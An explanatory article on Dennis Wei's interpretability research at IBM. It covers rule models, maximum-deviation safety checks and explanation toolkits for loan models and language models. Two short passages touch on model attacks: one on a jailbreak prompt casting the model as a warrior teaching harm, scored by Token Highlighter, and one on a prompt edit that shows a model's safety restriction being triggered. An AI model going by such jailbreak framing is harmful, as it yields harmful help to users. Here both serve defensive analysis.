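# Dennis Wei on trustworthy AI and interpretability

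## Dennis Wei's work and the record of his views

Dennis Wei is a senior research scientist at IBM Research who works on trustworthy machine learning, meaning methods that help people understand, check and correct systems that learn from data. His subjects include interpretability (how people can understand why a model gives its outputs), algorithmic fairness, causal inference and, in recent years, the explanation and control of large language models. Three positions recur in his papers: that models people can read directly are easier to check for safety, that no single type of explanation suits every user, and that explanation should be considered together with fairness and control over a model's behaviour.

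Wei trained as an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and physics in 2006, a master's in 2007 and a doctorate in 2011. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan. He first worked in signal processing, on problems such as designing filters with few components. At IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, where he belongs to the trustworthy AI group, he turned to machine learning that people can inspect. In 2018 he co-won the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO organised with partners.

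### The vocabulary of explanation

FICO asked entrants to build models that were both accurate and explainable, using a real dataset it supplied, and named winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University. The top score was based on how much a team's explanations helped a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to read them. "Explainable" can mean several things, and a bank's loan model is a convenient example for distinguishing them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) used the same example when it introduced AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source toolkit of explanation methods. Wei was one of the paper's twenty authors.

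Suppose the bank wants a model that takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns "approve" or "deny". It could fit a small decision tree to its past loans. The tree might deny anyone who missed a payment in the past year, then anyone else whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and approve the rest. Arya and colleagues call such a model directly interpretable, meaning that most of the people who need to understand it can do so from its own structure. Other authors call such models inherently interpretable. A short logical rule would also work, such as "deny if the applicant has a missed payment and a short credit history, or if debts exceed 40% of income". One of the eight methods in the first version of the toolkit learns rules of this form, with a few "and" conditions joined by "or".

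Suppose the bank finds that a neural network with a hundred thousand numerical weights predicts defaults better. Nobody can follow a loan application through those weights, but the bank can train the network and then use a separate method to explain its outputs. This is called a post hoc explanation. Unlike the small tree, which the applicant, the loan officer and the regulator can read directly, the network is separate from its explanation, and the explanation may not match what the network does.

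Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the model's rejection of an applicant named Bob. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all possible applicants. The full small tree is a global explanation, and Bob's path through it is a local one. The bank needs separate tools to explain the neural network locally and globally. To explain Bob's rejection, a method might search for a small change to his application that would have reversed the decision, such as lowering his debt payments from 45% to 38% of income. To explain the whole network, the bank might train a small tree to imitate the network's decisions and then read the tree. Arya and colleagues call this tree a surrogate model.

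It matters whether a person is reading the surrogate tree or the network itself. If the tree agrees with the network on 95 applicants out of 100, it describes the network well overall, but for the other five it gives reasons for a decision the bank did not make. That may be good enough for a regulator who wants to know how the network generally behaves, but the tree's explanation misleads Bob if he is one of the five.

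Arya and colleagues also describe self-explaining models, which do not fit neatly into either category. These models produce local explanations along with their outputs. For example, if past loan officers had written down their reasons, the bank could train a model to predict both a decision and a reason. The reason would come from the model itself rather than from a method applied later. Arya and colleagues note, however, that such a model need not be directly interpretable, so people may be unable to see how it arrived at the reason.

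Black-box access means being able to query a model and see its outputs without seeing its internals. With only this access, an outside auditor could submit Bob's application, note the denial, then lower the debt figure a little at a time, keeping everything else fixed, and record the point at which the decision changes. Other methods need access to the model's internals, which researchers call white-box access. Arya and colleagues recommend a contrastive method for a rejected applicant like Bob, but the version in their own software needs white-box access, so the bank could run it and an outsider with only query access could not.

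Black-box access describes how much of a model the person querying it can see, but people often use "black box" for a model that nobody can understand. If the bank put its three-line decision tree behind a web form, the public would have only black-box access to it, even though anyone shown the tree could read it in a minute.

Researchers differ in how they use "explainable" and "interpretable." Arya and colleagues state in a footnote that they use the two words "fairly interchangeably" and that some scholars distinguish them sharply. In the strict usage, an interpretable model is one like the small tree, and an explainable system is a black box with a post hoc explanation. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the abstract of an article about the FICO contest, describes the contest in these stricter terms. According to the abstract, the goal was to build a complicated black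 box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. In its own wording, FICO asks for accuracy and explainability, which allows either kind of entry.

The loose usage makes it harder to work out what Wei thinks. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), by Wei, Nair and colleagues, uses both words in its opening sentence, then turns to how interpretability helps measure how far a model can deviate from a trusted reference. When a paper from this group praises "interpretability", it might mean small trees, post hoc methods, or both, and the reader can tell which only from the method under discussion.

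### Talks, tutorials and the podcast

Wei has presented most of his work in joint papers. He has given fewer talks, and for almost all of them the only written record is an abstract or a notice.

The earliest item is *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, a February 2018 tutorial paper by Flavio Calmon, Wei and three others on adjusting a dataset before training so that a model picks up less discrimination from it. The Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (ACM FAccT, then called FAT\*) lists it among its tutorials. The conference notes that speakers presented only some of these tutorials at its meetings and that none of the papers went through peer review, so the listing does not show that anyone presented this one.

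The 2020 tutorial on AI Explainability 360 is much better documented. The programme of ACM FAT\* (2020) lists it in Barcelona on 27 January, in two ninety-minute sessions. The abstract from ACM FAccT names Vijay Arya, Amit Dhurandhar and Wei as presenters and credits seventeen IBM colleagues with the work behind it. AI Explainability 360's *ACM FAT\*2020 Tutorial*, the project's page for the event, lists an introduction and glossary, a web demonstration, a guide to choosing among explanation methods, and three worked coding exercises on consumer lending, health and nutrition, and medical images of skin. Participants downloaded a FICO dataset beforehand, so they could run the lending example themselves.

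Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, has entries for recordings of this tutorial. *AI Explainability 360* links to a YouTube video of the first half, which lasts an hour and 32 minutes, and *AI explainability 360 (full tutorial)* lists the whole tutorial. Neither entry includes a transcript. The abstract and outline are the team's texts, and the outline doesn't say which of the three presenters covered which topics. They are good evidence of what the tutorial taught, but they don't show how Wei himself put it.

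Seven weeks later Wei was due to teach a version of the same material alone. AI Explainability 360's *O'Reilly Strata Data & AI 2020 Tutorial* names him as the sole presenter of a three-and-a-half-hour session in San Jose on 16 March 2020, by which time the toolkit had grown from eight methods to ten. The session did not take place there because O'Reilly, the publisher behind the conference, postponed the event over COVID-19. Baldwin (2020) announced the decision on 3 March in *Postponing Strata Data & AI San Jose*, along with a plan to merge the event with one in New York that September. O'Reilly then gave up in-person conferences, as Publishers Weekly reported. An online event did run on 17 and 18 March, according to O'Reilly's *Strata Data & AI San Jose is postponed*, but there is no sign that Wei took part. This is a loss to the record, since a long solo tutorial would have shown how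 Wei orders the material and which parts he considers most important.

Northeast Big Data Hub's *Academic Data Science Alliance (ADSA) Special Interest Group (SIG) Meeting* invites data scientists to an undated community discussion with Wei about AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit for finding and reducing discrimination in machine learning models. The two-sentence notice supports little more than the claim that Wei spoke for IBM's fairness tools, or at least agreed to.

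The closest thing to a first-person account from Wei is a 25-minute interview with Jordan Gass-Pooré, host of the *Health and Explainable AI Podcast*, which the University of Pittsburgh's HexAI Lab released on 19 November 2025. They mainly discussed how to explain large language models, including *ICX360*, the toolkit that Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) built to explain a model's output in terms of the text the user supplied. According to the episode notes, they also touched on fitting explanations to different users, using explanations to guide a model's reasoning, student projects, and IBM's interest in working with university labs on healthcare.

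The podcast's producers wrote those notes, so their wording can't be quoted as Wei's. The notes establish that personalised explanation came up, but not whether Wei thinks it works or for whom. Pitt HexAI Lab's own episode list, *Pitt HexAI Podcast Series*, includes the interview as episode 35, but the theme is still blank and there is no transcript.

Two weeks after the podcast, Wei and Erik Miehling gave a joint demonstration at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The programme lists a three-hour slot on 2 December 2025 for *Learning to Steer LLMs with AI Steerability 360 and In-Context Explainability 360*. The demonstration was about using explanations of a language model's unwanted outputs to choose how to steer it, that is, how to change its behaviour. Here too the public text is an abstract, and it is as much Miehling's as Wei's.

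### Whose view a paper carries

Little of what Wei has said aloud is available in writing, so most claims about his views have to rest on papers, nearly all of which have several authors. His own speech is the best guide to his opinions, where a recording or transcript supports it. The next best is a paper he led, which in this field usually means one with his name first. The first author has generally done most of the work and shaped the argument, though every co-author has to accept the text. A paper that Wei co-authored but didn't lead shows that he was willing to put his name to its claims, but he may have contributed one algorithm and had no hand in the paragraph being quoted. Work by IBM colleagues without Wei shows what people around him think.

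The middle two categories are easy to confuse, because a paper on a researcher's page looks like that researcher's own work. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing, lists six papers from 2022 to 2026 on the page *Dennis Wei*. Wei is not the first author of any of them. He is second on four, fifth on one, and tenth of thirteen on the other, which describes IBM's toolkit for steering language models. The two papers mentioned so far with Wei as first author, the 2022 study of safety (six authors) and the 2025 paper on ICX360 (nine authors), are not on that page.

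The 2019 toolkit paper lists its twenty authors alphabetically, from Arya to Zhang, so Wei's position as nineteenth doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The paper is a joint statement, and the loan example and the definitions above belong to the whole group.

Statements by Wei's colleagues need the most care when they closely resemble his own. In his slides *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, Kush Varshney (2022), a research manager at IBM, separates AI ethics, which concerns what should be done, from trustworthy AI, which covers the techniques and software for doing it, and from AI governance, the processes that keep a system trustworthy in use. Varshney co-authored Wei's 2022 study of safety, which shares the slides' theme. The division is a fair guide to how people at IBM used the term "trustworthy AI" while Wei was writing. Wei may well accept it, but the slides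 present Varshney's view.

The rule applies to opinions. When a paper reports that one method ran faster than another or gave more faithful explanations, the strength of that result depends on the experiment, regardless of where Wei appears in the author list or whether he appears at all.

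## Why Wei favours models that people can read directly

Wei is first author of two papers that make the case for directly interpretable models. The 2019 paper presents a method for building them. The 2022 paper prefers them on safety grounds, because people can work out how far such a model might go wrong before relying on it.

### Adding up rules

In *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019) built predictive models called rule ensembles out of weighted rules. A rule is one or more conditions joined by "and", such as "age over 50 and blood pressure over 140". The model adds up the weights of the rules that hold for a given person. If the age and blood pressure rule adds 1.2 in a model of heart disease and "exercises weekly" subtracts 0.5, a patient who meets both rules gets a score of 0.7. The standard logistic formula converts that score to a probability of about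 67%. When the target is a quantity, such as yearly healthcare spending, the sum is the prediction.

The method learns the weights by minimising the average prediction error plus a penalty for complexity. Each rule's penalty is the size of its weight times a factor that rises with the number of conditions in the rule. In the experiments, this factor was 1.2 units for a rule with one condition and 1.6 for a rule with three. A rule that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of zero and drops out of the model. Raising all the factors together gives a shorter model, but usually a less accurate one.

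There are far too many possible rules to try them all. Thirty yes-or-no conditions combine in more than a billion ways. Earlier methods either generated a large list of candidate rules in advance or added rules one at a time and never revised them. Wei and colleagues used column generation, a technique from operations research that starts with a short list and extends it only as needed. The algorithm fits a model to the single-condition rules, then uses its errors to search for the missing rule that would help most. If the model underestimates the risk of older smokers, for example, "over 60 and smokes" is a good candidate. The algorithm adds that rule if its benefit exceeds its penalty, refits all the weights, and repeats. When an exact search finds no rule whose benefit exceeds its penalty, the current model is provably the best one for that objective. Most of the experiments used a faster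 approximate search, which gives no such proof.

The tests covered 16 classification datasets, one of them from the FICO challenge, and eight datasets with a numerical target. They compared Wei's method with RuleFit, which extracts rules from hundreds of decision trees, and with two kinds of model that are harder to read: gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and support vector machines. The strongest version of Wei's method had the best average rank of the eight methods compared, at 3.56 in classification against 4.00 for support vector machines and 5.31 for boosted trees. Most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant, so the results show that the method is competitive, but not that it is better. On the FICO data its squared error was 0.178, against 0.180 for boosted trees. On a dataset named "bike" it did much worse,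 explaining 69% of the variation against 84% for boosted trees.

The models also varied a great deal in length. In a count that gives longer rules more weight, the FICO model had about 52 rules, against 183 for the comparable version of RuleFit. On another dataset the count passed 1,300, which is too many for anyone to read in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues raised this problem themselves, but argued that accuracy tends to level off early, so a few tens of rules often come close to the best result, and that a reader can start with the largest weights. That is plausible, but they measured only the number and length of the rules and did not test whether people understood the models.

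### Finding the worst disagreement

Before 2022, the safety argument for readable models was mostly informal: a person who can see how a model works can spot something wrong with it. In the 2022 study, Wei and colleagues tried to put a number on this. They were concerned with wildly unexpected outputs for unusual inputs, the kind that training data barely covers. Their proposal was to compare a new model with one that people already trust and find the input on which the two disagree most:

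maximum deviation = the maximum of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the new model and f₀ is the trusted reference model, which could be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a decision tree that engineers have checked, or a medical device that a regulator has approved. D measures the gap between the two models' outputs, for example the difference between two predicted probabilities. C, the certification set, contains every input the model might receive, however unlikely. It includes a body temperature of 27°C, because a patient could be severely hypothermic.

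An invented mortgage example shows how the calculation works for two small trees. The reference tree gives a 0.8 probability of approval if the applicant's debt payments are at most 52% of income, and 0.1 otherwise. The new tree gives 0.9 if the applicant asked for preapproval, and 0.5 otherwise. Together, the two conditions divide applicants into four groups.

| Applicant | Reference f₀ | New model f | Deviation |
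|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, preapproval | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Low debt, no preapproval | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| High debt, preapproval | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| High debt, no preapproval | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The maximum deviation is 0.8, and the case to inspect is an applicant with high debt who asked for preapproval. The answer is exact even though debt can take infinitely many values, because each tree gives the same output everywhere within a leaf (the endpoint of a path through the tree), so the computer only has to compare leaves that overlap.

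Additive models allow a different shortcut. They give each feature its own curve and add up the values, so income's contribution doesn't depend on age. To find the highest output, the computer can pick the value that adds the most for each feature separately. With ten features of ten values each, that takes 100 checks instead of the ten billion needed to try every combination. The computer finds the lowest output the same way and repeats both searches for each leaf of the reference tree. The shortcut works only if the features can vary independently within the certification set.

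Tree ensembles, which average or add up many trees, are harder because the number of overlapping combinations of leaves can become very large. Wei and colleagues adapted a search that discards unpromising combinations and can stop at any time with a lower and an upper bound on the answer. They limited each run to two hours. For one set of random forests, the upper bound fell as the number of trees grew, perhaps because averaging made the predictions smoother. So the search can give useful bounds even for models that people can't easily read.

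If a model is a black box, the only general option is to query it many times and follow up the inputs that look worst. Wei and colleagues proved that this search has a better guarantee if both models divide into a few regions where the output changes gradually. The improvement disappears if either model is a black box. Even the better guarantee can be weak. In a simple case with ten features, halving the bound on the remaining error takes 4,096 times as many queries.

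In these results, the calculation depends on a model's mathematical structure, whether or not a person can read it, so they don't quite support the claim that readable models are safer. A tree with 10,000 leaves is unreadable, yet comparing it with an eight-leaf reference takes at most 80,000 checks. Conversely, the 2022 study treats rule ensembles as a special case of tree ensembles, so the calculation generally gives only bounds for Wei's own 2019 models, unless they use only single-condition rules. Readability becomes important after the search, when someone has to decide which of two conflicting models is right.

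### What the search turned up

Wei and colleagues tried this on the Adult Income data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The reference was an eight-leaf tree and the new model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular kind of additive model. The search looked for the new model's lowest prediction within a group that the tree classed as almost certain to be high earners. As the certification set grew, the search settled on people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the new model's curve for capital losses has an odd dip. People who report such losses to offset their gains usually have high incomes, so the dip may well be an accident of the data. The search found it automatically, though a person studying the curve might also have noticed it.

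The mortgage case used American loan records from 2018. Where the new additive model's predicted chance of approval most exceeded the reference tree's, the applicants all had debt payments above 52% of income and had asked for preapproval. The debt counted strongly against approval in the tree, while the preapproval request had a large positive weight in the additive model. An expert might side with the tree. Elsewhere, the tree gave one broad group of applicants the same 0.652 chance of approval, while the new model gave lower chances to those with low incomes and loans larger than the value of the house. Here an expert might find the tree too crude. Wei and colleagues therefore don't treat a large deviation as proof of danger, and they advise against using it as just another score to minimise.

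The study involved no human participants, so the experts in these examples are hypothetical. It shows that the method can find disagreements worth examining, but not that lenders would resolve them well.

Readable models can also deviate greatly from the reference. On the income data, trees with nine or ten leaves never differed from it by more than 0.114 on a scale that ends at 1, but some logistic regressions, which are simple weighted sums of features, differed by more than 0.94. The researchers could find out how large these differences were because the models were readable.

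### Why a later explanation gives no guarantee

Suppose a bank uses a neural network and explains it with a small surrogate tree. The bank might hope to learn how far the network could stray from the reference by comparing the surrogate with the reference. Wei and colleagues show that it would also need to limit the gap between the surrogate and the network on every possible input. The network's maximum deviation from the reference can't exceed the surrogate's maximum deviation plus the largest such gap. If the surrogate always stays within 0.05 of the network and within 0.3 of the reference, the network stays within 0.35 of the reference.

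A surrogate's error is hard to limit "on every possible input". Surrogates are usually trained to have a small average error, but one that does can still be off by 0.9 for a single applicant. In 2022 Wei and colleagues knew of no post hoc method that guaranteed a limit on the error everywhere, and finding the largest gap may be as hard as the original problem. They suggested training surrogates to control nearly all of their errors, but left open whether that would give even an approximate guarantee.

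They concede other limits too. The result depends on the reference model, and a company could choose one that hides a problem. For some tasks, such as driving, nobody can write down a readable reference for every situation, though simple rules may exist for particular ones, such as stopping or turning for an obstacle ahead. The worst case may be overly cautious because the certification set doesn't account for how likely an input is. The set may even include impossible people. The search on the income data produced female husbands, although those details contributed little to the deviation.

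Neural networks are the most serious gap. Existing methods could prove that a single network's output stays stable, but mostly for inputs close to a known one. Comparing two models across the whole range of inputs remained future work. The approach is therefore strongest for small models of tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications).

### Rudin's stronger claim

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further than Wei. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people should build interpretable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of using black boxes with post hoc explanations. One of her arguments is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches only 90%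 of the time, people can't tell whether to trust it in a given case.

Wei's inequality weakens this argument a little, because an imperfect explanation can still be good enough for a safety check if its error is small everywhere. But the inequality doesn't affect another of Rudin's arguments, that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Reading the model could settle that dispute, but even a tiny maximum deviation couldn't, because it measures only differences in outputs.

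Rudin also worries about the mistakes people make when they use a model. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and if staff mistype 1% of them, most people's forms will contain at least one error. With a short model, a judge could check the inputs and see what the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime.

Rudin's rule has exceptions. In their teaching slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Barnett and colleagues say that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible". In an interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin accepted black boxes where errors matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan.

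Wei's published position is milder. The 2022 study cites Rudin's argument and concludes that more interpretable models are preferable because their safety is easier to assess. A large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh that advantage. Wei also co-wrote the paper on AI Explainability 360, a toolkit that includes several post hoc methods, which suggests that he doesn't consider them unacceptable.

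### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

There would be little reason to use black boxes on tabular data if readable models were always as accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. She reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results led to much larger gains, because the team could find and fix errors in the data. She told AIhub that data on loans, crime and health is often too noisy to support a complicated model. Consistent with this, Rudin and colleagues report that a tree with seven leaves reached 72% accuracy on the FICO data, compared with 73% for the best black box.

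Broader comparisons are less favourable. The readable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, usually loses in them, though often not by much. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, gave a tuned ensemble of these machines a chess-style Elo rating of 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a form of boosted trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which uses the same system, gives the expected win rate for a 400-point lead as 91%. By that formula, LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should win on about 80% of datasets. Elo doesn't measure the size of the wins, but *TabArena* also reports that switching from the Explainable Boosting Machine to the best method for each dataset would have cut the error by 14.4% on average, compared with 8.3% when switching from LightGBM.

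Since then the best black boxes have pulled further ahead. The leaders are now tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables that use the rows of a new table as examples to make predictions for it. In the October 2026 rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), the top model, Kumo-Tabular, scored 1,957, while the tuned LightGBM ensemble scored 1,410. On a separate suite of 142 datasets, an untuned linear model came last of 41 methods. The boosted trees and support vector machines that Wei's rules matched in 2019 are no longer the best black boxes.

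Linear models are not representative of readable models in general, though. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the target was a number, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did clearly better than linear models. In classification, most methods' results overlapped, and no stable ranking emerged. The study included no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap that remains between them and readable models, but it shows that an unlucky choice of readable model can make that gap look larger than it is.

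The benchmark gap may also not carry over to the noisy problems Rudin has in mind. The developers of *TabAbax* filtered weak, noisy examples out of its training data, and they warn that it may do worse on real datasets of that kind. Their warning applies only to this model, and it doesn't show that a small tree would do better.

Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap by making neural networks easier to inspect. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable network that matched XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, on some datasets and fell slightly below it on others. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of known cases. The modified model reached 82.88% accuracy over 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original. A bank using it could list the past borrowers who influenced the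 prediction for a loan applicant and how much each one counted. The bank still couldn't see why the network treated those borrowers as similar to the applicant, so the method explains less than Wei's small trees do. It also doesn't by itself make the maximum deviation computable.

The evidence supports Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability need not conflict, but not the broader claim that readable models generally match black boxes on tabular data. Wei's argument can still hold if readable models are less accurate, since it rests on how easily people can check a model. A bank could train both kinds on its own records and measure how much accuracy the readable one loses. If the gap is one percentage point, as on the FICO data, an exact answer about the worst case is probably worth more than the lost accuracy. The choice is harder if the gap is closer to the 15 points that separated rules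 from boosted trees on the bike data.

There is not yet a language model that people can read directly, so anyone who wants to understand a language model's output, including Wei, has to explain an unreadable model instead. Rudin told AIhub that researchers "currently have no idea" how to make language models interpretable, or even what that would mean.

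## Why different users need different explanations

Wei's second position is that when nobody can read a model directly, the kind of explanation given should depend on who wants it and what they want to know. The fullest statement of this view is in the group's 2019 toolkit paper.

Arya and colleagues describe a gap between the explanations society was asking for and the ones researchers were producing. They think the gap exists partly because "explanation" has no precise definition, and that it has none because people in different settings need different things. A doctor may want to see known cases that resemble the patient's. A regulator wants to know whether the whole system complies with the law, while a developer wants to know where the model is unsure in order to improve it. Arya and colleagues call these types of people personas.

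### One loan model, three explanations

To match personas with methods, they drew a small decision tree whose branches are questions about the explanation. Will one fixed explanation do, or does the person want to ask follow-up questions? Is the aim to understand the data or the model? If it's the model, does the person care about one decision or all of them? Can people understand the model itself, or does it need a post hoc explanation? The last branch separates post hoc explanations by form. An explanation of one decision can point to features of the case or to similar samples from the data, and an explanation of the whole model can be a surrogate or a visualisation.

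They then followed the tree for three people at an imagined bank. A loan officer has to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant named Alice. The officer wants a post hoc explanation of one decision, in the form of samples, so the tree leads to a method called ProtoDash. It picks a few approved applicants in the data who resemble Alice and gives each a weight. These cases can reassure the officer that approving Alice is consistent with other approvals, but they don't show which of her details mattered to the model.

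Bob, the rejected applicant, follows the same branches of the tree until the last one, where he needs an explanation based on features instead of samples. That branch leads to the Contrastive Explanations Method, which finds the smallest part of his application that is enough to keep the decision the same, and what must be absent for the decision to stand. For example, Bob's high debt might be enough to get him rejected, and a long credit history might be the missing feature that would have changed the decision.

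A bank executive cares less about Alice or Bob than about whether the model's decisions generally rest on sound reasons. That calls for a global explanation, and the tree leads to ProfWeight. This method uses the complex network to set how much each training example counts, then retrains a simple model on the reweighted data. The reweighting should make the simple model more accurate, but not necessarily a closer copy of the network. Arya and colleagues also offer a more direct option, training a short logical rule on the network's own predictions.

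This example strongly supports the position because the three answers aren't interchangeable. Bob can't learn what to change from Alice's neighbours in the data, and the executive can't learn how the model treats everyone else from Bob's debt. The bank could follow Wei's first position and avoid most of the separate methods by using a small decision tree, but the three people would still look for different things in it.

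### From loan forms to prompts

ICX360, which Wei led jointly with Ronny Luss, explains a language model's output in terms of its prompt. All such explanations are local and post hoc in the 2019 tree, so Wei and colleagues add three dimensions on which they can differ.

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the model they need. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet may see only its text. Some services also reveal the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word), an intermediate case that Wei and colleagues call "dark-grey-box". With full access, a method can use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, or the model's attention scores, which link output tokens to input tokens. Methods also differ in input granularity, meaning whether an explanation points to tokens, phrases, sentences or whole documents.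 Finally, they differ in output granularity, meaning whether they explain each output token separately or a longer stretch such as a sentence. All three methods in ICX360 explain longer stretches, which Wei and colleagues think may be easier to interpret.

One of the three, Token Highlighter, scores individual tokens and can average those scores over larger units. The ICX360 paper demonstrates it on a jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. The prompt casts the model as a warrior who trains recruits in self-defence. Token Highlighter measures how much each token contributes to a compliant reply such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The sentence about teaching recruits to cause physical harm scored 0.190, while the two harmless sentences before it scored 0.152 and 0.136. This could help a developer harden a model against attacks, but it is of little use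 to a doctor checking a summary.

These dimensions describe methods more than people. Wei and colleagues mention doctors and business consultants as users but don't say which settings suit each group, so the paper has no equivalent of the officer, the applicant and the executive.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

The ICX360 method closest to Wei's own work is MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Monteiro Paes and Wei contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, and Wei wrote most of the toolkit's code for the method. The paper's diagram uses a question about where Beyoncé was born. The context has one sentence on her professions and another that reads "Born and raised in Houston she rose to fame in the late 1990s". The model answers that she was born and raised in Houston, and MExGen explains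 this answer in five steps.

1. It splits the context into parts, here the two sentences. The user can exclude parts that are of no interest, such as standard instructions.
2. It deletes one or a few parts at a time and runs the model again. Without the second sentence, the model replies that the answer isn't in the context.
3. It turns each new output into a number with a function called a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, this can be the average log probability of the original answer given the shortened context. If the model returns only text, it can be the similarity between the new answer and the old one. In the example, "Not in the context" gets 0.01.
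4. It scores the parts. In the simplest version, a part's score is the scalarizer's value for the full context minus its value without that part. If the full context has a value of 1, the second sentence scores 0.99.
5. It splits the highest-scoring parts into phrases or words and repeats the process, leaving the rest whole to save queries. Deleting the words about fame leaves the answer unchanged, at 1.0. Deleting "and raised" as well lowers the value to 0.4.

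Two other versions of step 4 delete combinations of parts. C-LIME fits a linear formula that predicts the scalarizer's value based on which parts are present. It needs about five or ten queries per part, whereas LIME, the older method it adapts, uses thousands of queries by default. L-SHAP averages the effect of deleting a part over different combinations of its neighbours.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how faithful the explanations were by deleting the parts each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means the method found parts that mattered more to the model. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was in question answering with Llama-3-8B, where C-LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. C-LIME's one loss was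 narrow, 32.1 to 33.2. Deleting one part at a time did nearly as well as the more elaborate versions, scoring 54.9 in the same Llama test.

They also asked two models to rank the parts of their own context by importance. In a comparison that used probabilities, C-LIME scored 18.9 on one set of news summaries with IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. With text alone, the scores were closer, at 15.4 and 12.4. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, they were nearly equal on another set of news articles, at 14.1 and 13.5. Both models are well behind today's best, so the comparison should be repeated with stronger models. The test also suits MExGen, because both delete text and use the same scalarizer. It shows that MExGen is good at finding text whose removal changes the output, which is one reasonable meaning of "important".

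### Changing the question

A contrastive explanation for a language model is a small edit to the prompt that would have changed the response in a specified way. The contrastive method in ICX360 comes from *CELL your Model* (2024), by Wei's IBM colleagues Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar. The user first chooses how the new response should differ, for instance by contradicting the old one or being less helpful. CELL then masks a few words, has a second model fill the gap, runs the edited prompt and scores the result. It continues from the most promising edits until the score passes a threshold or it reaches its query limit, and it is designed to make as few edits as possible.

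In an example from the ICX360 paper, a model answered the question "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" with "Airline". After ten queries, CELL changed "best way" to "best price", and the answer became "$1,099". A separate language model classified the two answers as contradictory.

The example also exposes a weakness in the method. "Airline" and "$1,099" don't contradict each other, since they answer different questions. A traveller who wondered why the model recommended flying over taking the train would learn nothing from them. Bob's contrastive explanation was useful because it identified something he could change about himself, while an edited prompt may only show that a different question gets a different answer. Luss and colleagues give a more useful example, in which a language model was asked about the worst part of its job. When they changed "worst" to "most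 important", the model gave an informative answer, which suggests to a developer that "worst" had triggered its safety restrictions.

### Looking inside the model

ICX360 explains outputs only in terms of inputs, so it leaves out mechanistic explanations, which describe the internal components that produce a behaviour. Wei has worked on these separately, as second of six authors on *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin et al., 2026). The paper introduced CircuitLasso, a method for finding circuits, which are small networks of components that drive a particular behaviour.

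Single neurons are poor building blocks for a circuit because each one responds to many unrelated things. CircuitLasso therefore works best on the output of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express neural activity as a much larger set of features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. Earlier methods looked for connections by altering components and estimating the effects, which takes too much computation with so many features. CircuitLasso only records the features' activity over many sentences, then uses linear regression to predict each feature in a later layer from the features in an earlier one. A penalty on the coefficients pushes most of them to zero, and the rest are the circuit's connections.

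Yin and colleagues first tried the method on neurons and other raw components, in 17 cases with known circuits. It got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, compared with 2.98 for the best alternative, but took 16 seconds per case instead of 49. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, they traced a feature for words ending in "-self" through five layers. They also found a connection between "-self" and hunger or thirst, probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Regression can't distinguish such coincidences from real influence, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating the coefficients as exact causal effects.

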